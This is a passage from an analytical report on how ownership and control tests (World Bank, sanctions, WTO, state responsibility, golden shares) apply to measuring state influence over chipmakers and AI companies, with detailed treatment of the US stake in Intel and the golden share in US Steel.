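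The World Bank uses a much lower threshold of 10%. Its Businesses of the State database, introduced in 2023, covers about 76,000 companies in 91 countries in which a state holds at least that share, directly or indirectly. The bank wanted to see how far governments take part in markets, and a majority rule would have left out thousands of minority stakes. National accounts also use 10%, but a company with between 10% and 50% of the votes in another is said only to have "some influence" over it, which is weaker than control. The US government owns about 10% of Intel, so a small change in the number of shares could move the company above or below the World Bank's threshold.

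The database is a good source for claims about profit if the analyst uses each company's actual percentage. Its list of names would mislead anyone who read it as a list of companies that governments run.

When the US Treasury freezes the assets of a person, company or government, banks need a quick way to tell which other companies to treat as frozen. Under the Treasury's guidance of August 2014, these are all companies in which sanctioned parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, so two sanctioned shareholders with 25% each are enough. Under the previous rule, from 2008, a single sanctioned owner had to hold at least 50%. Control alone does not trigger the current rule, so if a sanctioned person runs a company but owns only 40% of it, its assets are not automatically frozen. The Treasury can still sanction the company by name.

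The Treasury does look at control when it decides individual cases. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+, the parent company of the Russian aluminium producer Rusal. The sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska had reduced his stake in En+ from about 70% to just under 45%, but the Treasury had also required limits on his votes and a board with a majority of independent directors. Evidently, a stake below 50% was not enough to convince officials that he had lost control.

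The percentage rules can give very different results for chains of companies. If a government owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of an AI developer, multiplying the two stakes gives the government a 25% interest in the developer's profits.

| Rule | Is the developer the state's? |
|---|---|
| World Bank database | Yes, since 25% is above the 10% minimum |
| US sanctions rule, if the government is under sanctions | Yes, since there is 50% ownership at each link |
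| OECD guidelines | No, unless other facts show control |
| National accounts | No, unless another indicator shows control |

Under the sanctions rule, the Treasury treats the holding company as blocked once the government's stake in it reaches 50%, and then counts the holding company's stake in the developer in full instead of multiplying the two percentages. If both stakes rose to 51%, the government's interest in the profits would increase only from 25% to 26%, but statisticians would find a voting majority at both links and classify the entire developer as part of the public sector.

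### Public bodies in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may charge extra duties on imports that a foreign government has subsidised. Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, the support must come from "a government or any public body". If a state-owned mill sells cheap steel to a pipe maker, whether the sale counts as a subsidy depends largely on whether the mill is a public body.

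The leading case is DS379. The United States had imposed duties on Chinese steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres, partly because the manufacturers had bought cheap materials from state-owned suppliers. The US Commerce Department treated these suppliers as public bodies mainly because the Chinese state owned most of their shares. A WTO panel accepted this and held that a public body was any entity a government controlled.

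In March 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, reversed the panel on this point. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. Majority ownership alone did not show that the government had meaningful control over a company's conduct, let alone that it had given the company such authority. Meaningful control could be evidence of governmental authority, but an investigator had to look at what the company did and how it related to the government.

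China won on the suppliers, for which the Commerce Department had relied mostly on ownership, but lost on its state-owned banks. The department had more evidence about the banks, including the government's role in choosing their chief executives and a law requiring banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. The state was the majority owner of both groups, so the results differed because of the evidence about how it used its position.

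Ron Kirk, then the US trade representative, accused the Appellate Body of overreaching. The United States argues that a government can use the resources of a company it controls as if they were its own, so a transfer from the company is in substance a transfer from the government. If investigators must also prove governmental authority, a state can avoid the rules by subsidising industries through its companies. The European Union and Japan later took a similar view, and said in a joint statement with the United States in January 2020 that it was not necessary to show governmental authority.

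The American argument is more relevant to AI capability because it concerns whose resources the government can use. Few people who ask whether a state can use a company's chips care whether the company performs a government function. But the Appellate Body had a good point about evidence. A majority shareholding gives a state only an opportunity to direct a company. State control is better documented for the Chinese banks than for the steel suppliers, because the investigators had found laws and appointments through which the state could direct the banks.

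The subsidy agreement also covers private companies if a government "entrusts or directs" them to provide the support. In a 2005 dispute over the rescue of the South Korean chipmaker Hynix by its creditors, the Appellate Body said that mere encouragement was not enough and that it would usually expect some form of threat or inducement. This test comes close to one based on the state's power to direct a company, since it can apply where the state owns no shares. But it requires evidence that the government used its influence in the case at hand, so an unused power does not qualify.

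### Responsibility for what a company does

The law of state responsibility has its own concept of attribution, which concerns actions. Lawyers attribute an act to a state when they treat it as the state's own, which makes the state responsible if the act broke international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Three of its articles matter most for companies.

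Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. Anything they do in their official capacity is an act of the state. A computing laboratory inside a defence ministry would normally fall under this article.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority. The commission's examples include private security firms that act as prison guards and airlines with delegated powers over immigration. Only what these bodies do in that role counts as an act of the state. If a government gave an AI company legal power to decide visa applications, the company's visa decisions would be acts of the state, but its sales of chatbot subscriptions would not. The Appellate Body drew on this article in DS379, which helps explain why it put so much weight on governmental authority.

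Article 8 covers people or groups who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A company that carried out a cyberattack on an intelligence agency's orders could fall under it. State ownership alone is not enough, because international law respects the separate existence of companies, according to the commission's commentary. In the cases it discusses where a state-owned company had seized property, the seizure counted as the state's act only if the state had used its ownership to bring it about, or if the company was exercising public powers.

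Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 should require, and the two main positions come from cases about armed conflict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped to select targets. The court held that this was not enough, and that Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including its support for the rebels.

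The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes during the Bosnian war. The judges had to decide whether the conflict was international. They held that it was, because Yugoslavia had *overall control* of the Bosnian Serb army. Under this test, a state controls an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, even if it does not direct each operation.

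In 2007 the International Court of Justice returned to the issue in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The court accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but rejected it as a test of responsibility because it would make states answerable for too much that they had not directed. It applied the effective control test and did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, though it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent it.

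The two standards would also lead to different results in some AI cases. Suppose a ministry pays for a company's cyber unit, supplies its equipment and helps plan its campaigns, but the unit carries out one attack on its own initiative. The attack would probably count as the state's act under overall control, if a court were willing to treat the unit like an organised armed group, but not under effective control. Funding alone does not establish control under either standard, which counts against using the funding criterion as a proxy for control.

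These rules also cannot be used to determine who has an unused capability, because they apply only after something has happened and cover only the conduct in question. If a government has a legal right to commandeer a company's chips but has never exercised that right, there is no act to attribute.

### One company under all the tests

An analyst could borrow these rules to classify Tarn, the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips. Tarn's government holds a non-voting 10% stake, the defence ministry pays for 60% of the chips, and an emergency statute lets the government put its own work first.

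| Test | What the test is for | Result for Tarn | Claim it can help to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Measuring the public sector and its debts | Private, if Tarn has other customers | The government can direct the company in normal times |
| OECD guidelines | Guiding states as owners | Probably private, depending on the ministry's rights to use the chips | The government can direct the company, or sometimes use its assets |
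| World Bank database | Finding the state's business interests | Included, at 10% | The government profits |
| US sanctions rule | Freezing the property of sanctioned owners | Not covered | The government profits, but only as a yes or no at 50% |
| WTO public body rule | Deciding whether support counts as a subsidy | Private, unless the government directs it to give support | The government has directed the company |
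| State responsibility | Deciding who answers for an act | Only acts under the state's authority, instructions or control | The government has directed a particular act |

Neither the ministry's 60% share of the cost nor the emergency statute by itself makes Tarn public under any of these tests, although in a crisis the statute would matter more than everything else on the list. An analyst who applied the national accounts rule would report that the state had none of Tarn's chips, which would correctly reflect who sets the company's policy in an ordinary year.

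These tests are of little use in assessing claims about use. The OECD's clause on long-term use of assets is the most relevant, but a government can have plenty of computing time without the decisive influence that the OECD requires. The contract is better evidence for such a claim than any classification of the company.

A government's power to stop a company fits these tests worst. The housing decision counted vetoes, but only as part of a wider case for control, and statisticians and the OECD leave out ordinary licensing rules. Anthropic was a private company under all of the ownership and control rules when the Commerce Department's licensing order led it to switch off two models for everyone.

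## Measuring shareholdings: Intel, other US stakes and state investment funds

Under the ownership criterion, the size of a government's stake depends on which shares the analyst counts. News reports usually put the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel at 9.9% or 10%. In late June 2026, however, the government held only about 5.8% of Intel's shares outright, and a further block depended on payments the government had not yet made.

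### The Intel agreement clause by clause

Intel signed the agreement with the Department of Commerce on 22 August 2025. The terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that a listed American company files after a major event. The government paid with money it had already promised Intel as grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. The original grant terms did not require Intel to give up any shares.

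- Money: The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that the department would now pay early, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government's own use.
- Shares: In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new ordinary shares. The government would get 274.6 million for the early grant money, at $20.74 each, and 158.7 million for the Secure Enclave money, at $20.00 each. The average is $20.47, the price that most reports quote.
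- Escrow: The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, which means that a third party keeps them for the time being. One share comes out for every $20 that Intel receives from the programme. If the programme ends with shares still in escrow, the government gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the rest.
- Board and information: The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information.
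- Votes: The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend. There are three exceptions, discussed below.
- Warrant: The government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the part that makes chips. This right lasts for five years.
- Resale: The government could not sell for the first year. It may now do so, but only through large public offerings and not to a single buyer of its choice.
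- Grant conditions: The department released Intel from its obligations under the main grant agreement, as far as the law allows. The Secure Enclave conditions stayed in force.

The last clause affects how much control the government can be said to have over Intel. Grant agreements of this kind usually tie payments to building particular factories. The government gave up most of that control and received shares, which give it a stake in the company's earnings.

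The warrant works as a penalty for selling most of Intel's foundry business. If Intel sold while its shares stood at $56.28, their price on 6 November 2026, the government could buy shares worth $13.5 billion for $4.8 billion. The other shareholders would bear the $8.7 billion difference. Intel could still sell, so the government does not have a veto. In its report for the quarter to 27 June 2026, Intel said the warrant was not exercisable and was not expected to become so.

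The warrant is probably more relevant than the percentage to a claim about whether the United States can make advanced chips at home, because it discourages Intel from parting with its factories. So far those factories make chips almost entirely for Intel. Outside customers accounted for $293 million of the foundry's $5.8 billion revenue in that quarter.

### How much of Intel the government holds

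The commonly cited 9.9% seems to come from dividing the 433.3 million new shares by the roughly 4,370 million that existed before the deal. A shareholding is normally a fraction of all the shares, including the new ones, which gives 9.0%. The percentage has fallen further because Intel has since issued shares to others, including 214.8 million to Nvidia in a deal that closed in December 2025.

The escrow makes a bigger difference. By 27 June 2026 Intel had released only about 16 million of the 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares, and 143 million remained in escrow. Intel had about 5,044 million shares outstanding in mid-July, apparently not counting those in escrow. The table shows the government's percentage under several assumptions, all of them supposing that it has sold no shares.

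| Shares counted | Government's shares | All shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside escrow in late June 2026 | 290 million | 5,044 million | 5.8% |
| If Secure Enclave payments stopped for good | 362 million | 5,115 million | 7.1% |
| If the government makes every payment | 433 million | 5,187 million | 8.4% |
| If it also uses the whole warrant | 674 million | 5,428 million | 12.4% |

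The best single figure for an ownership count is 5.8%, with a note that the stake will likely be 8.4% once the payments are complete. Both figures are below the World Bank's 10% threshold for a business of the state.

The value of the stake is much less stable. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values all 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June, when Intel closed at a record $140.94, and at about $24 billion on 6 November. The November figure is about $16 billion without the shares that were in escrow in June. The government's claim on the company hardly changed over those months, so market value is a poor measure of how much of Intel's capability belongs to the state.

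The claim on profits has not produced any regular income either. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government can turn its gain into cash only by selling shares. President Trump said in July that the country had made $60 billion or $70 billion. The paper gain on all the shares, including those in escrow, was about $52 billion at the June peak and $15.5 billion by early November.

### What the votes are worth

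Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the US stake in Intel in incompatible ways. Trump announced on Truth Social that the United States "fully owns and controls" 10% of the company. A few days earlier, Lutnick had told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*).

The government's Intel shares are ordinary voting stock, so calling them "non-voting" is wrong. But the government has promised most of its votes to Intel's board and can sell the shares only in certain ways. It therefore does not fully control its own shares, and they do not give it control of a tenth of Intel's factories.

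The result of a close shareholder vote can depend on whether the government's shares carry no votes or must be voted for the board's candidates. Suppose some shareholders want to replace Intel's directors, and every shareholder votes. If the government's 290 million shares carried no votes, the challengers would need just over half of the remaining 4,754 million. Because the government must vote for the board's candidates, the challengers need just over 2,522 million of the full 5,044 million votes, or 53% of the shares the government doesn't hold. This requirement makes Intel's existing management harder to remove, and Intel warned investors that the deal would reduce other shareholders' influence.

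The government can vote as it likes in three situations:

1. when a vote concerns an action that would break the agreement or the terms of the warrant;
2. when a proposal seeks to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
3. when a proposal would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

These exceptions protect the government's position without giving it a say in Intel's products or customers. With 5.8% of the votes, the government would lose any such contest unless many other shareholders agreed. Intel called the stake "passive ownership", and it fits the definition of a passive stake used here.

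The department's promise to stay passive has limits, however. According to Intel's list of risks, the department can amend the terms on its own to comply with future changes in federal law. No other part of the government made any promise, so a regulator could still refuse Intel an export licence, for instance, or Congress could pass a law that affects its business.

Court documents also suggest that the government had considerable influence over Intel before it owned any shares. On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. That month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays this from WIRED's report on a shareholder lawsuit against Intel's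 board and the department. According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could say no but warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict.

The directors found the proposed terms unattractive, according to the board's minutes, but they approved the deal two days later. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, notes that the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

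Even on Intel's account, the government had strong bargaining power because it controlled money that the company was counting on. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024. According to the board papers, the company was also told to consider how a friendly administration could help it with customers. This helps explain why Intel issued the shares. The government had this power before it held the shares, and a government without a stake can have similar power.

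### Why lists of US government stakes disagree

Intel is the best-known item in a growing portfolio. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, points out that no federal agency publishes an official list. Several outside organisations keep their own, and their totals differ:

- On 30 July 2026, Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, the tracker of the Council on Foreign Relations, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion since January 2025.
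- In early September, Scott (2026), in *Trump's $27.7 Billion Government Equity Stakes Draw Unexpected Interest From Progressive Democrats*, gave a total of 31 companies and $27.7 billion.
- In late October the Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals with more than 40 companies, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate of about $30 billion.
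- On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put the number of companies at 41.

Part of the increase is real, because the government kept making deals. But the July tracker has more deals than the September list has companies, so timing cannot fully explain the increase.

One difference is whether a list counts deals or companies. A company that makes separate deals with two agencies counts twice in a list of deals but once in a list of companies. A deal can also involve more than one agency. Hillman attributes 24 deals to the Commerce Department, seven to Defense, six to the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a US government development bank, and two to Energy. These add up to 39, but the total is 37, so at least one deal must appear under more than one agency.

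Lists also differ in what they count as a stake. Hillman includes "quasi-equity", meaning arrangements that resemble shares but are not ordinary shares. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, has unusually explicit rules for its *Government Ownership Dashboard*. The dashboard counts warrants, options and convertible securities even if the government has not yet turned them into shares. It also includes deals that have yet to close and the golden share in US Steel, which gives the government vetoes but no normal financial interest.

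The dashboard leaves out stakes in a single project or joint venture if they give the government no interest in the company behind it. It also leaves out the DFC's regular investments, because Congress expressly authorised them in 2018. This second exclusion is large, since the DFC has invested in nearly 70 funds, companies and projects abroad, according to *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* (Henagan, 2026). Hillman's tracker includes DFC deals, but only those announced since January 2025.

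Accurate lists of government stakes can give different totals because they follow different rules. Suppose a government has dealings with four companies. Alder has issued shares to two ministries in separate deals. Birch has given the government a warrant that it has not used. Cedar has announced a share sale to the government that has not closed. Dogwood has sold shares to a state development bank under a long-standing programme. A list of all announced deals has five entries. A list of companies under the Cato Institute's rules has three, because it leaves out Dogwood. A list of only the companies whose shares the government already holds has two, Alder and Dogwood.

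An earlier version of the Council on Foreign Relations tracker described $26.5 billion across 29 deals as "invested". By July the wording had changed to "announced investments", which is safer because a government may announce a deal long before it pays or receives anything.

None of these totals measures AI capability. The portfolio includes critical minerals, energy and logistics, and one deal gives the government 35% of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela. Intel's $8.9 billion made up nearly a third of the July total. An analyst comparing AI capability would discard most of the other entries, and should record the size and terms of the stakes that are left.

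### A share of export revenue

A government can also take a percentage of a company's revenue without owning shares in it. According to Price and colleagues, in August 2025 the Trump administration was requiring the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to pay it 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences.

A 15% share of revenue is very different from a 15% shareholding. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips in China under these terms, it would owe the government $1.5 billion even if it made a loss on the sales. A shareholder with 15% would have a claim on the company's worldwide profits, but would get nothing in a year without a dividend. The shareholder would also have voting rights, while the revenue share comes with none and ends when the sales stop.

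An ownership count should therefore record this arrangement as zero. The payment resembles a tax or a licence fee, and it depends on the government's power to deny, because the companies cannot legally export the chips without permission. The arrangement may even make the government less inclined to use that power. Export controls are supposed to keep advanced chips out of China, but under these terms the government earns more when more chips go there. Kalash's warning that a state might hesitate to regulate a company it partly owns also applies here, even though the state has no stake in these companies.

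### Proposals for OpenAI and Nvidia

*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that talks on OpenAI's idea of giving the US government a 5% stake were at an early stage in July 2026. An earlier Bloomberg report suggested that OpenAI had first raised the idea more than a year before. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and a similar share of Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. The plan might need an act of Congress, and no agreement had become public by early December.

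The idea of a stake in Nvidia is newer and less developed. Trump told the New York Post on 24 November that he had thought about it but did not "bring it up at this point". Two days later, nobody had disclosed an amount, a percentage or an agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026). On 1 December, Semafor cited senior White House officials who wanted people to take the idea seriously. Trump had still not discussed it with Nvidia, according to Faisal's *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (2026).

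Neither proposal belongs in a count of what the government owns. The government does not yet hold shares in either company through these plans, so they give it no votes or claim on profits. The terms are also unknown, and a percentage alone would not be enough to classify a stake. A 5% stake with a veto over new models would need different treatment from a 5% stake with no votes.

Forecasts of proposed stakes should go in a separate table from current holdings. For example, a proposed 5% stake with a one-in-five chance of going ahead has an expected size of 1%. That can be a sensible number in a forecast, but it does not describe anything the government has, and the eventual stake will be either zero or close to 5%.

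For an ownership count in early December 2026, the entries would look like this:

| Item | Stage | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intel shares outside escrow | Issued | 5.8% of Intel, as of late June |
| Intel shares in escrow | Signed, but mostly dependent on payments | None yet, with a note of up to 2.6 further percentage points |
| Intel warrant | Signed, but its condition has not occurred | None, with a note |
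| Nvidia and AMD export payments | A charge on sales | None |
| 5% of OpenAI | Early talks | None |
| Stake in Nvidia | An idea that Trump has raised in public | None |

Even a completed OpenAI deal would add almost nothing to a count of chips by owner, because OpenAI owns very few chips. A stake in Nvidia also would not add the chips that Nvidia has sold.

### Following shares through a chain

States often invest through funds and subsidiaries, so the state may not appear in a company's list of shareholders. Suppose a state owns 60% of a fund that owns 30% of an AI company. There are three common ways to describe the state's position.

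1. The *look-through share* multiplies the percentages: 60% of 30% is 18%. If the company paid out $100 million in profit and the fund passed on its part, the state would get $18 million.
2. The *weakest-link share* is the smallest percentage in the chain, here 30%. The reasoning is that a state with 60% of the fund can decide how the fund votes, and the fund has 30% of the company's votes.
3. A majority rule asks whether there is more than 50% at every link. The fund passes and the company does not, so the rule finds no state control.

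The look-through share is right for claims about profit. The weakest-link share is better for claims about votes, but only if the state controls everything above the last link. If the state had 40% of the fund and a private investor had the other 60%, the weakest link would still be 30%, although the private investor would decide how the fund voted. The majority rule avoids this error but, as in the national accounts, a small change in a shareholding near 50% can change the result.

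A state may also hold shares in a company through several chains, and the look-through shares then add up. For example, suppose Trump's idea led to the government owning 10% of Nvidia. Nvidia owns 214.8 million Intel shares, about 4.3% of the company, so the government would gain a look-through share of 0.4% in Intel, in addition to the 5.8% it holds directly. The government would not gain control over Nvidia's votes at Intel.

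Multiplying shareholdings along a chain of companies doesn't show who can use the factories at the end of it. Intel owns 51% of the subsidiary that holds two of its new Arizona chip factories, and the investment firm Brookfield owns the other 49%. The US government's look-through share of the factories is therefore about 2.9%. But Intel has the right to decide what the factories are for and to buy everything they make. A comparison based on profit would therefore assign nearly half of the factories to Brookfield, while one based on who can use them would assign all of the output to Intel.

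### China's national chip fund

China's main vehicle for investing in chipmakers is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund. Its third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) of registered capital. The finance ministry was the largest shareholder, with about 17%, followed by an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank with about 10.5%. Seventeen other investors supplied the rest, including five large state-controlled banks with around 6% each.

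Suppose this fund buys 20% of a chipmaker. An analyst who counts only the finance ministry as the state would multiply the ministry's 17% share of the fund by 20% and get 3.4%. Adding the development bank's share raises this to 5.5%. If the analyst counts every investor in the fund as part of the state, the look-through share is the full 20%. The state's actual claim on profits is somewhat lower than that, because the large banks also have private shareholders.

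The result of a majority rule depends just as much on whether investors are counted separately or together. No single investor has a majority of the fund, so nobody controls it if each is counted separately. National accounts combine the votes of all public bodies, which makes the fund plainly public. The second treatment is more convincing, because almost all the investors answer to the central government or to local governments. Even so, the fund's 20% of the chipmaker would not give it majority control unless other state bodies held enough of the remaining shares.

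When comparing China with the United States, an analyst who counts the shares held by every Chinese state bank, city fund and state-owned company should also count those held by US state pension funds and other public investors. Otherwise the difference between the two totals will partly reflect a difference in method.

### Fund managers and passive investors

Percentages can also mislead when the investors in a fund do not run it. In a typical private investment fund, a manager chooses what to buy and how to vote the shares. The other investors, known as limited partners, supply most of the money and receive most of the profits, but normally have no say over individual companies.

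A state can have more influence over an AI laboratory with a smaller financial interest in it, depending on who manages the fund that holds the shares. If a state supplies 40% of the money for a privately managed fund that owns 10% of a laboratory, its look-through share of the laboratory is 4% before the manager's fees, but it controls none of the fund's votes. If a state agency manages the fund instead and private investors supply 90% of the money, the state's look-through share falls to 1%, but its agency casts all of the fund's votes, which make up 10% of the laboratory's total.

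Anthropic has foreign state investors, and the size of their stakes is uncertain. The sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore both bought shares when the company raised $13 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic did not announce how much each fund bought, but the whole round came to 7.1% of the company, which sets an upper limit. More than a dozen other investors took part, so each fund must have bought much less than that in the round.

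A table of ownership should name the state behind each holding. Combining the Qatari and Singaporean funds' stakes in Anthropic into a single "state's share" would make little sense, because the two states have different interests and neither regulates the company. Information on who could stop a model belongs in a separate table.

The Central Intelligence Agency helped to set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 to invest in young companies whose technology might be useful to intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel usually takes small stakes. It is a non-profit organisation without shareholders, so the government owns 0% of it and the look-through share of anything it buys is also 0%. But public money pays for most of its work, and the agencies help to decide what it looks for. The source of the money and the purpose of the investment are therefore better evidence of the government's role than the chain of shares.

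### General Motors as a test of majority ownership

Most of the stakes described so far are too small to give a government control. The US government took a larger one when it rescued General Motors during the financial crisis. It put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker and received about 60% of its shares, Price and colleagues note. It eventually sold them at a loss of roughly $10 billion.

With 60% of the votes, the government could elect General Motors' directors, and it chose most of the company's first board after the 2009 bankruptcy. That board replaced the chief executive before the end of the year. But the Treasury had said that it would not interfere in daily operations and would vote only on matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions, and President Obama said that he had no interest in running the company. The government mostly used its shares to choose the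 company's leaders, and let them decide which cars to build.

The government's most forceful intervention came before it held a majority stake in General Motors. In March 2009 its car industry task force asked the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and he did. The government had lent the company billions of dollars, and the company could not survive without more.

The case does not prove that majority ownership is harmless or useless, because the government held back as a matter of policy. A different president could have used the same votes to install compliant directors. A state with 60% of an AI laboratory could likewise appoint a board that offered it every new model. However, this would take time, and in many legal systems the directors would still have duties to the company and its other shareholders. In a crisis lasting a few days, an owner without legal power to give orders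 might not be able to replace the board in time.

Ownership is therefore a good criterion for claims about profit, provided that the analyst separates issued shares from promised ones and traces each chain of ownership to the final owner. It is useful for claims about control only when a state has enough votes to choose the board, and even then it shows what the state could do, not what it has done. A stake like the one in Intel is too small and too restricted to justify counting the company's AI capability as the state's. The government got what it wanted from both Intel and General Motors because it controlled money they needed, and it became a major shareholder only afterwards.

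## Finding control without ownership: golden shares, board seats and party influence

A golden share usually gives a government real powers over a company but no meaningful part of its profits, unlike the US government's position in Intel, where it has a claim on profits but very little say. An ownership table shows almost nothing for a golden share, so the analyst has to look for evidence elsewhere, mainly in company charters.

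### How a golden share works

A company's charter creates its shares and sets out the rights each class carries. To make a golden share, the company adds a class containing a single share to the charter and lists the decisions that have no legal effect without the holder's consent.

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatised companies from hostile foreign takeovers, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales. European governments used them less after the European Court of Justice ruled that several were unjustified restrictions on the free movement of capital. A veto in a charter may therefore be worth little if someone challenges it in court.

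Most golden-share rights only let the holder refuse what the company proposes. However, a veto over stopping an activity lets the holder make the company continue it, for example by refusing to let it close a factory. If an AI company needed a government's consent to end the defence ministry's access to a model, the government could make it keep supplying that model but could not make it build a new one.

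### The golden share in US Steel

In June 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden had prohibited the purchase in January, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers for security risks. President Trump reopened the case and allowed the deal on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Under the agreement, US Steel issued one golden share to the US government, and Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028.

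Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* that the golden share in U. S. Steel pays no dividend and that its holder cannot transfer it. The share lets the holder appoint and remove one director and veto certain decisions. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the ten clauses of the June 2025 charter that require the holder's consent.

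| US Steel needs consent to | Exceptions and end dates |
|---|---|
| Change its charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or incorporate abroad | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Ends in June 2027 for the Granite City plant and June 2035 for the others; temporary idling and emergencies are exempt |
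| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Make a large acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | None |
| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from state lenders and research support in Japan are exempt |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
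| Make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers are exempt |

Some of these clauses come close to a power to direct. US Steel has to keep its plants and spend the money Nippon Steel promised. It also needs permission to depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions, which presumably means legal complaints about unfairly cheap imports. But nothing on the list would let the government order the company to build a mill outside the agreed plan or sell steel to a particular customer.

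The charter names Donald Trump personally. While he is president, he or his designee gives or refuses consent, and at any other time the Treasury and Commerce departments do. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) stresses this difference, and Techdirt sees the arrangement as one politician's capture of a company rather than nationalisation. The difference probably matters less for attribution than it seems, because a later president would appoint the heads of both departments and could expect them to listen.

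### What the government has done with the share

The first test came within three months, in early September 2025, when US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that production there would stop in November. The company planned no layoffs or pay cuts, and the workers were to keep the plant ready for a restart, according to Newsday. After Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the chief executive about the plan, US Steel dropped it.

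Fortune (2025) describes this as the president using his power to halt the shutdown. But in the White House's account, which Bernard (2025) quotes from the Associated Press, the administration blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". By that account, Trump never formally refused consent. This matters because the charter exempts temporary idling, and US Steel could perhaps have argued that a plant with a full workforce and a maintenance plan was only temporarily idle. The company gave way before anyone had to decide whether the exemption applied.

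In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand. The golden share may have helped by keeping the plant in working order, but it would be a mistake to list the restart as a government order.

Trump formally used the appointment right in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, to make David Shapiro a director. He also named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights on Trump's behalf. Shapiro was the chief counsel of a Commerce Department investment office and appears to be the lawyer who had warned Intel about the consequences of rejecting its deal.

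The share can also affect decisions when nobody invokes it. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the security agreement was complicating contract talks between US Steel and its main union in September 2026. A company that needs consent to cut base pay or close a plant can make fewer credible threats in a negotiation.

The government committed $8.9 billion for a passive stake in Intel. It put no capital into US Steel, but received one share, one director and ten vetoes. The ownership criterion gives 5.8% for Intel and zero for US Steel, yet the government's shareholding has changed what a factory does only at US Steel. Ranking the two companies by state ownership would therefore put them in the wrong order for any claim about control.

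### China's special management shares

The Chinese version is the *special management share*, usually 1% of a subsidiary. The Communist Party proposed it in 2013 for state media organisations that had become commercial companies, and a 2017 regulation extended it to online news services. The shares were meant to give control over published content, which helps explain why they are held in particular subsidiaries.

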